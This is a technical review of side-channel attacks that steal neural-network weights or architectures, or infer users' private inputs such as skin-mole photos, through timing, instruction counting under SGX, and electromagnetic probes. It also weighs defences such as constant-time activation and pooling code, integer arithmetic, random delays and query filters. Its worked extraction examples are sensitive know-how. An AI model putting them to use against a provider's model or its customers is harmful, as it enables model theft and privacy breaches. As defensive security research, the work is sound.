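Side channels other than timing may help extract more kinds of networks. Label-only methods for recovering weights had worked only on fully connected networks. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Zaid, 2024) combines these methods with a side-channel attack on an embedded device, which it uses to split a more complicated network into parts.

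## Side-channel extraction on real servers, accelerators and devices

Most of the timing attacks described so far ran in a simulator, on the researchers' own workstation or on a microcontroller. A commercial model usually runs on a server shared by many customers, and an outside attacker can measure only when each reply arrives.

### The cost of one neuron

Take a single neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit. The subnormal attack halves the range of candidate inputs at every step, so with 31 bits besides the sign it needs about 31 steps per weight. Vipat expected each step to take 1,000 to 100,000 repeats on a real machine. The lower estimate gives

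784 × 31 × 1,000 ≈ 24 million

timed runs, and the upper one gives 2.4 billion. At a thousand queries a second, that takes between seven hours and four weeks. At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for a commercial image filter, it costs between $58,000 and $5.8 million. The approximate copy of a whole face-analysis service made with Knockoff Nets cost about $30.

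These runs reveal only the sizes of the weights. Finding the signs can take about 50 times as many runs, and finding the bias takes even longer.

Even the upper estimate assumes very little noise. By the formula given earlier, 100,000 repeats are enough only if the standard deviation of the noise is at most about 50 times the delay the attacker wants to detect. For one slow multiplication of 38 nanoseconds, the limit is 1.9 microseconds. Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, timed round trips between New Jersey and a Google server about 700 miles away in South Carolina. The trips averaged 13.1 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 1.1 milliseconds.

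With that much noise, each step would need about 34 billion repeats. At a thousand queries a second, finding the sizes of one neuron's weights would take about 26,000 years. An attacker could discard unusually slow replies, but would have to cut the noise nearly 600-fold to reach Vipat's upper estimate.

### Other obstacles on a working service

Many servers process queries in batches. The reply time then depends on the whole batch, including other customers' inputs, which the attacker doesn't know. An attacker might get around this by filling the batch with copies of one input, but only if the service accepts queries quickly enough and few other customers are using it.

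The subnormal attack also needs a processor that handles subnormal numbers slowly. Graphics processors reportedly don't slow down on them, and neither do Intel's matrix circuits. On an ordinary processor, whether the attack works depends on the software. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, point out that Gongye and colleagues don't say whether their attack works on the machine-learning libraries that companies use. These libraries often multiply several numbers with one instruction, so several slow products may cause only one delay.

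In a convolutional network, one running time combines the slowdowns from many weights. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. If the attacker sets every pixel to zero except one in the middle, that pixel is multiplied by all nine weights of a three-by-three filter. In a layer with 64 filters, the running time then includes the slowdowns from 576 weights, and the attacker can't tell which weight caused which slowdown. If the layer adds no border to the picture, a corner pixel is multiplied by only one weight per filter, but the attacker would still have 64 weights in an unknown order.

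Attacks that recover weights layer by layer are harder on deep networks, because the attacker uses the recovered layers to calculate the next layer's inputs, so errors carry forward. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that measure power and radiation, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) estimated how these errors build up. In MobileNet, a compact image classifier, each value in the second layer depends on 27 filters in the first. Adding 27 independent errors of equal size makes the typical error √27, or about 5.2, times as large. This calculation leaves out the second layer's own weights, and small weights may shrink the errors.

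The researchers also added random errors to the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10. MobileNet stayed above 77.8 per cent accuracy only if the correlation between the altered and original weights was above 0.9994. They put the best accuracy of existing extraction attacks at 99.75 per cent, which would fall short of that threshold. Depth alone didn't determine how much error a network could tolerate, since DenseNet-121, with 121 layers to MobileNet's 27, kept 80 per cent accuracy at a correlation of 0.997.

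An attacker can still use a damaged copy of a model. Horváth and colleagues note that the attacker can train it further on other data, and that small errors in the weights may matter little for crafting adversarial examples.

### What remote timing has revealed

Remote timing attacks work best when two running times differ by much more than the time of one slow multiplication. The running times of different architectures can differ this much. Companies often take a public network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own task. In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the public network behind a service.

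They fine-tuned 15 versions of each of 27 public networks on CIFAR-10. Ten versions of each served to build a profile, and the other five served as targets. The attack has two stages:

1. Time ten queries to the target and keep every architecture whose recorded range of times includes the result.
2. Send five adversarial images that the remaining architectures tend to classify differently. Compare the five highest probabilities in each answer with the profiles, and choose the architecture that matches most often.

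The right architecture stayed on the shortlist for 133 of the 135 targets. After the second stage, the attack identified it for 88.8 per cent of them on average, with fewer than 20 queries per target.

The targets ran on the researchers' own server behind a simple web interface. An attacker who doesn't know what processor a commercial service uses would have trouble recording comparable times. The second stage also depends on the model's output. Different architectures often gave an image the same top label, so Shukla and colleagues used five probabilities. Poisoning could therefore disrupt this stage, although they didn't test this.

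A thief can use the attack to learn which public network to start a copy from, an advantage that Knockoff Nets probably had. The attack doesn't reveal the fine-tuned weights.

Akinsanya and Brennan tried to learn about the pictures that other customers send. They studied adaptive networks, which save time by doing less work on easy inputs, so the running time depends on the picture. Some of these networks output a prediction after an early layer if its confidence is high enough, and others skip layers.

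The attacker is on the same network as the victim, for example in the same office, and times the victim's encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Beforehand, the attacker sends pictures of known classes to the service, times the replies, and trains a small neural network to guess the class from the reply time.

In one test, the service classified photographs of skin moles as benign or malignant, and the attacker timed it over the public internet. When the service ran an adaptive network called RANet, the attacker guessed the class of 69 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. In one group of pictures with similar running times, which made up 23 per cent of the total, the attacker guessed 86 per cent correctly. The adaptive networks in the test tended to recognise benign moles sooner than malignant ones.

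Network noise weakened the attack. With BlockDrop, an adaptive network that skips layers, the attacker was right on 99 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures in the most revealing group over a local network and 76 per cent over the internet. Each group covered only about 5 per cent of the pictures. Over the internet, the researchers averaged ten timings of each picture, whereas a real customer would normally send a picture once. They also assumed the server doesn't process pictures in batches.

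The same kind of test failed to extract useful information from ordinary networks. An attacker who timed AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110 over a local network classified at most 50 per cent of the mole pictures correctly. These networks do the same amount of computation for every picture, so any remaining timing differences were too small for this attack to use.

Prediction poisoning wouldn't stop the attack on adaptive networks, because the attacker never sees the victim's answer. Gradient masking might weaken it, because a saturated network gives almost every picture a high confidence score, so nearly all of them would take the first exit and the times would vary less. Looser exit rules had a similar effect in the tests, lowering the attacker's best result for any group from 95 to 75 per cent with RANet on a local network.

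Researchers have also tried early exits in language models, where the same kind of leak could reveal something about a user's text. Even without early exits, each token takes time to generate, so an observer can roughly estimate the length of the answer from the total time. Neither leak reveals any of the model's weights.

### Attackers inside the server

An attacker who controls the server's operating system can count instructions exactly instead of relying on a noisy clock. Companies that run a confidential model on someone else's machine sometimes use Intel SGX to guard against such an attacker. SGX creates an enclave, a part of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the operating system can't read it, but the operating system still decides when the enclave runs.

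Spielman and colleagues used a program called SGX-Step to interrupt the enclave after every instruction and record which block of memory it had just used. This let them count how many instructions each activation function took. The exponential function in SGX's standard library takes 17 instructions if its input is above about 88.72, because the result is too large to store. It takes 18 if the input is below about −103.97, because the result is practically zero. Most other inputs need a longer calculation.

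Suppose a neuron has one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of 5. As the attacker raises the input, the count changes at 41.86, where the weighted sum plus the bias reaches 88.72. As the attacker lowers it, the count changes at −54.485, where the total reaches −103.97. This gives two equations:

41.86w + b = 88.72

−54.485w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second from the first gives 96.345w = 192.69, so w = 2, and then b = 5. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns and needs at least 12 equations. The attacker gets the bias and all the signs from the same calculation, without reading the network's output.

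The main target was a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons, with 1,200 weights and biases in total. With 20 search steps per equation, the attack needed about 12 × 100 × 20 = 24,000 runs, plus some for calibration, and the average error was below 1 per cent. With 55 steps, the average error fell to about 0.04 per cent, but the largest error in any parameter was still about 15 per cent. At 55 steps, a neuron with 784 inputs would take about 43,000 runs, compared with at least 24 million for the subnormal attack.

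The researchers chose the exponential activation function because it shows the leak most clearly. They also recovered the first layer of a small network with sigmoid functions, but not its second layer. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so the first layer couldn't produce sums large enough to reach the second layer's outer thresholds. They found thresholds closer to zero but couldn't determine their signs.

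Defensive distillation could make this attack easier, because larger weights would help the attacker reach the outer thresholds in deeper layers. Spielman and colleagues didn't test distilled networks.

The leak also depends on the library. PyTorch's sigmoid leaked, but the sigmoid, softmax and ReLU in standard TensorFlow didn't. In the small version of TensorFlow inside the enclave, the ReLU leaked only when the researchers switched off the compiler's usual optimisations. The method may work beyond SGX, because other researchers have stepped through programs in the same way under AMD SEV and Intel TDX, which protect whole virtual machines.

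The attack by Dizani and colleagues on Intel's matrix circuits needs less control. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same server, sends inputs to the model and times its replies. Multiplications with more zeros finish sooner, so the attack compares each random pattern of zeros and non-zeros with its inverse.

Suppose the model has four weights, and only the first and third are non-zero. The input 1010 produces two non-zero products and its inverse, 0101, produces none, so 1010 takes longer. The attacker keeps the slower input of each pair and discards pairs whose times are too similar. Four inputs can remain: 1010, 1110, 1011 and 1111. Their first and third positions are always 1, while the second and fourth are each 1 only half the time, so the attacker concludes that the second and fourth weights are zero.

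With 64 weights, the attack classified 60 per cent correctly after five minutes and all of them after 50 minutes. At that rate, the first layer of a network with 784 inputs and 50 neurons would take about three weeks, and the attacker would learn only which weights are zero. This reveals little about an ordinary trained network, which has few weights of exactly zero, but more about a pruned one, from which the provider has removed unimportant connections.

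The timing difference was clear only when the matrix circuits had been idle between multiplications. Constant traffic on a busy server might therefore hide the leak.

### Attackers with a probe

Someone with physical access to the device can measure individual operations. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recovered weights from the electromagnetic radiation of two microcontrollers. They opened the chip's package and placed a probe close to the chip to get a cleaner signal.

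On these chips, the radiation depends on how many binary ones a stored number contains. The attacker therefore guesses a weight, multiplies it by known inputs, and checks whether the number of ones in each product matches the radiation. To take an example with whole numbers, a weight of 3 turns the input 5 into 15 (1111 in binary, four ones) and the input 11 into 33 (100001, two ones). A weight of 4 gives 20 (10100, two ones) and 44 (101100, three ones). Stronger radiation for the input 5 than for 11 therefore favours a weight of 3 over 4.

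The researchers did this with floating-point numbers, typically using 1,000 recordings per weight, and chose the guess with the highest correlation. In one case, they recovered 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. Random inputs of ordinary size are enough. The weight recovery doesn't use the model's answers, so poisoning can't affect it, and gradient masking doesn't hide the products either. The recordings also show the timing of the activation functions and contain patterns that show the number of layers and neurons.

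Horváth and colleagues list similar attacks on ordinary processors, graphics processors and FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) up to early 2024. Of the six attacks on graphics processors, five recovered only the architecture and one recovered weights. The list includes no attacks on Google's TPU accelerators or on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

Most of the attacks that recovered weights did so only for a single three-by-three filter, which has nine weights. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights, so copying a network with millions of them would take a lot of work. The attacks worked best on networks with one-bit weights, where one attack recovered every weight correctly.

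Measuring a chip's electromagnetic radiation can also reveal differences that timing can't. On a 28-by-28-pixel image, a 3-by-4 filter and a 4-by-3 filter are each applied at 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications, so their running times should be nearly the same. Horváth and colleagues could tell the two apart by recording the radiation of an FPGA accelerator.

They also used the radiation to guess which handwritten digit a network was processing, and were right 88.6 per cent of the time without knowing its architecture or weights. As with remote timing, learning something about the input required far less knowledge of the model than recovering its weights did.

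These attacks suit devices that leave the owner's control. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine.

The table lists the attackers roughly in order of how close they must get to the hardware.

| Access needed | Study | What leaks | Largest model attacked | Does the attack read the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a web interface | Shukla and colleagues | Which of 27 public architectures the service uses | Large image classifiers, including ResNet-152 | Yes, the five highest probabilities |
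| Queries, and the same network as the victim | Akinsanya and Brennan | Class of the victim's picture | Adaptive versions of ResNet-110 | No |
| A program on the same server | Dizani and colleagues | Which weights are zero | One layer with 64 weights | No |
| Precise timing of each layer | Gongye and colleagues | All weights and biases | Digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 neurons | Yes, the logits |
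| Control of the operating system | Spielman and colleagues | Weights and biases of the first layer | First layer with 1,200 parameters | No |
| A probe at a microcontroller | Batina and colleagues | Weights, activation functions, numbers of layers and neurons | Small fully connected and convolutional networks | No |
| A probe at an FPGA or graphics processor | Attacks listed by Horváth and colleagues | Architecture, and sometimes weights | For weights, mostly a single filter | No |

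## Defences that remove or blur the timing signal

A provider can stop a timing attack by making the computation take the same time for every input, by hiding timing differences with random delays, or by refusing the queries that reveal them. Making the time constant often adds little overhead, but each fix removes only one source of timing differences.

### Treating subnormal numbers as zero

The subnormal attack depends on a slow routine that the processor uses only for numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶. Vipat recommends avoiding that routine, and x86 processors, which include most Intel and AMD server chips, have two settings for this. "Flush to zero" replaces a subnormal result with zero, and "denormals are zero" treats a subnormal input as zero.

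In the earlier example, the attacker found a weight of 0.25 from the jump in running time just below an input of 2⁻¹²⁴. With both settings on, the smaller product becomes zero and should take no longer to compute than the larger one, so the jump disappears. Tests based on the timing of additions also fail, because two tiny numbers that nearly cancel now add up to zero.

Vipat warns that the settings make calculations slightly less accurate, which could change the label of an input very close to a class boundary. But a neuron with 784 inputs adds up 784 products, and flushing them all to zero changes the sum by less than 784 × 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁵. A change that small normally disappears in rounding.

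Vipat calls the proposed remedies effective in the conclusion, but the thesis contains no measurements of them. The settings also don't stop other leaks. Kohlbrenner and Shacham found timing differences among values that aren't subnormal, and Dizani and colleagues' attack on Intel's matrix circuits uses zeros. A ReLU written with an if-statement also leaks as much as before.

### Computing in 8-bit integers

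Providers often convert a trained network to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. If a layer's weights lie between −0.02 and 0.02, for example, the provider can divide each one by 0.02/127 and round to the nearest whole number, so that 0.013 becomes 83. The provider converts the values passed between layers in the same way. Whole numbers have no subnormal form, so the subnormal leak disappears. The conversion loses some precision, since rounding moves each weight in this example by up to 0.00008.

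Converting only the weights to integers is not enough. The attack can't measure integer weights above 1, but the software still has to multiply each neuron's sum by the scale, here about 0.00016, which can give a subnormal result. An attacker could look for the jump in timing there, and would need to halve the search range only about seven times to tell 127 possible sizes apart. Vipat argues that the attack breaks down for weights above 5 because multiplying them by a tiny input gives infinity, but that can't be right, since 10⁻³⁸ times 200 is only 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

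Some providers use 16-bit floating-point numbers instead. Vipat notes that x86 processors convert these to single precision before calculating, so the leak remains.

Even a network that uses only integers can leak information through the timing of its activation functions. Maji and colleagues showed this on a neuron with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit bias. As on the floating-point neuron, they timed the ReLU while raising one input at a time. They found that the bias was positive and that the sum reached or passed zero when one input was raised to 108, another to 36 and a third to 14.

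The bias can't be larger than 128, so the first weight must be −1 and the bias 108, since a weight of −2 would need a bias above 200. The second weight is then −108/36 = −3. The third is −8, because 13 × 8 = 104 is less than 108 and 14 × 8 = 112 is more.

The researchers recovered a two-layer integer network exactly, but their copy of the floating-point version had errors of up to 1 per cent. Rounding the weights to a few possible values helped the attacker here, because a rough measurement was enough to pick the right value.

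### Constant-time activation functions

Constant-time code avoids such leaks by running the same instructions for every input. To do this for a ReLU, Maji and colleagues replaced the if-statement with operations on binary digits. For an 8-bit sum p, they compute

out = ~(p >> 7) & p

The leftmost digit of p is 1 if p is negative and 0 otherwise. The shift p >> 7 copies this digit into all eight places. The symbol ~ swaps ones and zeros, and & keeps a one only where both numbers have one.

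| Step | p = 123 | p = −123 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 01111011 | 10000101 |
| p >> 7 | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| ~(p >> 7) | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| out | 01111011, or 123 | 00000000, or 0 |

The researchers also had to fix floating-point multiplication, which their ATmega328P microcontroller does in software and which takes longer for some digits than others. They gave all the weights in a layer the exponent of the largest one and stored only each weight's sign and digits. Weights of 1.75, −1.32 × 2⁻¹ and 2⁻² become 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, which the processor can treat as whole numbers with a fixed binary point.

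A multiplication then took 300 cycles, up from an average of 147.6. But 25 multiplications with their additions took only 25 per cent longer, 8,541 cycles compared with 6,828, because the additions became much simpler. The weights also needed a quarter less memory. However, small weights lose precision. A weight a thousand times smaller than the largest in its layer loses about ten binary digits.

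Code that runs in constant time can still draw varying amounts of power. Maji and colleagues recovered the sign and size of a weight from the power consumption of their constant-time multiplication. The power trace of their new ReLU also differed between positive and negative sums, because the processor handles eight ones in one case and eight zeros in the other. After about 25 measurements, the difference passed 4.5, the usual threshold for evidence of a leak. Measuring power requires physical access to the device, which a remote customer doesn't have.

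Nakai and colleagues used a simpler fix against their own timing attack. They kept the branch in the ReLU and padded the faster path with two instructions that do nothing, so that both paths took equally long. This added 56 bytes to the program and about 2 microseconds to each run, or 0.001 per cent of the total time. With the fix, most attacks on 1,000 digits succeeded only when ε was between 0.25 and 0.55, compared with 0.05 to 0.25 before. The researchers suspect that other timing differences, such as those in the multiplications, still influenced the attack but gave the attacker no useful information.

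This padding works only if the programmer knows how long each instruction takes on the chip. The version with binary operations has no branches whose running times must be made equal, so it should be easier to port to other processors.

Some steps take longer on some inputs than on others. The object detector that Biton and colleagues attacked takes longer to clean up its boxes when there are more of them. A constant-time version of this step would have to process the largest possible number of boxes for every picture. If 30 boxes normally reach the clean-up and the limit is 300, comparing every pair takes 44,850 comparisons instead of 435. A lower limit would save time, but the program might then discard boxes around real objects in a crowded picture.

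### A leak in PyTorch

Most companies build neural networks with libraries such as PyTorch instead of writing their own code, and a single branch in a library's code can make every model built with it leak. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, traced such a leak to max pooling, a common step in convolutional networks that divides a layer's output into small windows and keeps only the largest value from each.

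PyTorch's code went through the values in a window one by one and stored the largest so far, using an if-statement to update it whenever a larger one appeared. A window of nine values took one update if the largest came first, and nine if the values rose from first to last. The total number of updates, and therefore the running time, depended on the picture.

The researchers timed a small convolutional network on pictures from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes form 45 pairs. They counted a pair as distinguishable if one class was slower than the other in clearly more than half of the repeated runs. On an Intel Xeon processor, the total running time distinguished 43 pairs. The running time of one max-pooling layer alone distinguished all 45, and that of the other distinguished 44. When the researchers replaced max pooling with average pooling, which lacks max pooling's branch, the running times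 of those layers distinguished fewer than half of the pairs.

They then trained a second network to guess the class from the timings, and it was right 99.35 per cent of the time. But each guess used 50,000 timings, 500 for each of 100 pictures from one class, so a customer who sends one picture once reveals far less.

Their fix puts the new value and the current maximum into a two-element array and uses the result of the comparison, 0 or 1, to choose between them. The code now makes an assignment for every value, whatever their order. Guessing accuracy fell to 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from chance. The researchers do not report how much the fix slows the network.

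After the fix, the two pooling layers still distinguished 25 and 16 pairs of classes, but this doesn't necessarily mean they still leaked, because the rule for counting pairs is lenient. With 20 runs, for example, two classes with identical running times would count as distinguishable about half the time.

Shukla and colleagues also tested networks trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any single training example. The timing attack still guessed the class with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Differential privacy changes a network's weights, as gradient masking does, but not its pooling code. Although the experiment didn't include a masked model, it supports the argument that a defence applied during training doesn't remove a timing leak in the software.

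The researchers reported the problem to Meta in January 2022. Meta called it a valid issue that might lead to changes, but said it was not serious enough for a reward.

### Adding random delays

A provider can add a random delay to each run instead of making every run equally long. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* does this for activation functions on a microcontroller, to stop attackers from telling which function a network uses. The researchers drew each delay from a normal distribution and timed every function on 2,000 random inputs.

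| Activation function | Average time without delays | Average time with delays |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.02 ms | 6.31 ms |
| Sigmoid | 0.45 ms | 6.72 ms |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.52 ms | 6.81 ms |

With delays, the times for all three functions ranged from about 3 to 10 milliseconds, so a single timing no longer identified the function. But the averages for the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent were still 0.50 milliseconds apart, because the delays have the same average for every function and so raise all the averages by the same amount.

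An attacker can therefore average the delays away. All the delayed ReLU and hyperbolic-tangent times lay between 2.69 and 9.93 milliseconds, so their standard deviation can't exceed 3.6 milliseconds. By the earlier formula, n ≈ 40 · (s/δ)², an attacker needs at most about 2,100 timings of each function to tell the two apart. Tyvodar and colleagues did something similar against their own random delays.

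The researchers' test found no leak, but it compared different inputs to the same function rather than different functions. Random delays hide differences that are small enough. Without delays, ReLU's running time varied by only 0.0003 milliseconds between inputs. Even with delays that had a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, an attacker would need about 440 million timings per input to detect that difference.

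How much the delays slow a network depends on its size. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, as in the last layers of the large classifier VGG-19, the researchers calculate that delays add at most 11 per cent to the running time. By the same method, a neuron with 50 inputs would take more than six times as long as it would without delays. Nakai and colleagues' two extra instructions protect a ReLU better and add almost no running time.

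A remote service can also hold every reply until a fixed time has passed. Averaging doesn't help the attacker then, because all the replies take equally long. The fixed time has to cover the slowest possible run. For a first layer with 784 inputs and 50 neurons, that is a run in which all 39,200 multiplications are slow, which adds about 1.5 milliseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor. Holding replies wouldn't stop an attacker on the same server who can see when the model finishes.

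### Refusing suspicious queries

The subnormal attack uses inputs that are nearly all zeros to search for weights, so Vipat suggests a filter that rejects any input with too few non-zero pixels.

The filter has to run before the model. Otherwise, a slow multiplication delays the refusal as much as it would have delayed the answer. If the filter refuses the query before the model runs, the attacker learns only how long the filter took. A rule that counts pixels is also safer than a second neural network, which could slow down on tiny inputs and leak its own weights.

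But counting zeros doesn't catch every query in the attack. When Vipat's method works out the signs of the weights, it sets most of the other pixels to 1, so the input is almost white. Even the search for a weight's size doesn't strictly need zeros, because it looks for one slow multiplication, and the others take their normal time whatever ordinary values the other pixels have. So an attacker could probably hide the tiny number in a normal photograph.

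A stricter filter could accept only values that an image file can contain, which would rule out inputs near 10⁻³⁸. It wouldn't affect customers who send ordinary images. However, it wouldn't suit models that take scientific measurements or other data without such a limit, and it wouldn't stop timing attacks that use ordinary pictures, such as those by Nakai and Biton and their colleagues.

Other detectors compare each query with earlier ones. PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019) checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a normal distribution, as they tend to in ordinary use. In 2020, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector of the kind Vipat tested, which looks for queries too similar to recent ones. It averages only the distances to the most similar stored queries. If the average is too low, the provider can refuse the query and block the sender.

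In Vipat's test, the average was 0.04 for the gradient attack and 0.01 for the plain timing attack, so a threshold that catches the first would also catch the second. Interleaving the timing attack's searches for different weights raised its average to 1.4. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the plain timing attack had 100 stored queries and the others had 50. Vipat also gives no threshold, so it is unclear whether a working detector would flag an average of 1.4.

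The figure of 1.4 is also hard to explain. It is about √2, the distance between two black pictures that each have one white pixel in a different place, but the search soon moves to much smaller inputs. After ten halvings from 1, the tested pixel is below 0.001 and the picture is almost black. Two such pictures are very close even if the attacker is testing different pixels. Interleaving may therefore hide a complete attack less well than the score suggests.

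On a real machine, the attacker would also have to repeat each input many times, and the detector would measure a distance of zero between the copies. The attacker could spread the repeats out so that the detector has discarded the earlier copies, but this would fail if the provider stored enough queries.

Similarity detectors could also catch timing attacks that use normal pictures. Nakai and colleagues' attack starts by changing one pixel at a time by 0.05, so two queries that change different pixels are only 0.07 apart, close to the score of the gradient attack. However, a detector would be harder to use on their target, a microcontroller in the attacker's hands, because it has little memory for storing queries and there is no account to block.

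### Protecting the answer and the running time together

A provider who wants to protect both the returned probabilities and the timing has to combine several defences. ModelGuard-S could limit what the probabilities reveal. Integer arithmetic, or the processor's flush-to-zero and denormals-are-zero settings, would remove the subnormal leak, and constant-time activation and pooling functions would remove the input-dependent branches. A filter in front of the model could refuse inputs that no honest customer would send. None of these defences makes the model itself more robust, so the provider would still need adversarial training to resist adversarial examples.

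The poisoning also has to take constant time. GRAD² sorts the classes by value before it changes the probabilities, and some sorting methods take longer for some orders than for others. If the time varied with the answer, the defence could leak part of the information it is supposed to hide.

Nakai and colleagues came closest to testing such a combination, with a constant-time ReLU on a microcontroller that returned only labels. But they tried only their own timing attack, and an attacker can still train a copy on the labels. Shukla and colleagues combined constant-time pooling with differential privacy, which reduced the accuracy of the class guesses to 13.2 per cent. Neither Vipat nor Maji and colleagues tested their timing defences on a model with poisoned probabilities. A direct test would give an attacker a real server's poisoned answers and reply times, and measure how much better the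 resulting copy is than one made from the answers alone.
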